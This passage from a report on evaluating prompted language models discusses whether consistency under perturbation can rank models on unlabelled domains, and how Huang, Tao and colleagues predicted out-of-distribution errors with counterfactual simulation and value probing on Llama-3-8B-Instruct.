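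No study found for this report ranks prompted models by consistency on an unlabelled new domain and checks that ranking against accuracy, for either sentiment analysis or NLI. Lu and colleagues come closest, but they used public benchmarks and did not test a change of domain. The high τ values that Ng and colleagues found for RoBERTa can't substitute for such a study, because those classifiers shared an architecture and a training procedure. Prompted models often differ in both, and ranking by consistency worked much less well for pools of mixed architectures.

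A direct test would use unpublished reviews or sentence pairs from several domains, perturbations that people have checked, greedy decoding, and a fixed instruction for each model. It should also report τ separately for each prompt given to the same model. Until such results exist, a shop choosing between prompted models should label a sample of its comments and use consistency only to find texts worth rechecking.

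### Predicting errors from inside the model

Another approach is to examine how a model reaches its answer. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this approach mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose internals can be inspected. In one task, the model must decide whether an item's price lies between two limits, so it has to work out whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one. The researchers first find where the network stores such intermediate results.

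Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, copies an intermediate result from a new question into the network while it processes other questions it is known to answer correctly. If the output changes as the copied result implies, the network is probably still using the mechanism that worked before, and the method predicts a correct answer to the new question. Like a consistency score, this tests whether an answer survives changes that shouldn't matter, but the changes are made inside the network. A second method, value probing, trains a small classifier to read the intermediate result from the network's internal state, and treats an unclear reading as a sign that the answer may be wrong.

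The researchers altered their five tasks in ten ways, for example by changing the language or adding spelling mistakes. Counterfactual simulation predicted errors best in eight of the ten cases. When the currency format in the price questions changed, counterfactual simulation had an AUROC of 0.856, while the best confidence measure reached 0.631. On the unaltered questions, confidence had reached 0.804.

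None of the five tasks was sentiment analysis or NLI. The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so the results concern the prediction of single errors, not a model's accuracy on a whole domain or the ranking of several models. The method also requires access to the network's internals, labelled examples from familiar data, and a known mechanism for the task. On MMLU, a set of exam questions for which Huang and colleagues knew only a partial mechanism, confidence did slightly better than counterfactual simulation on unaltered questions (0.810 vs. 0.785). A star rating can depend on many remarks in a review, and finding the mechanism that combines them would probably take far more work than labelling a few hundred comments.
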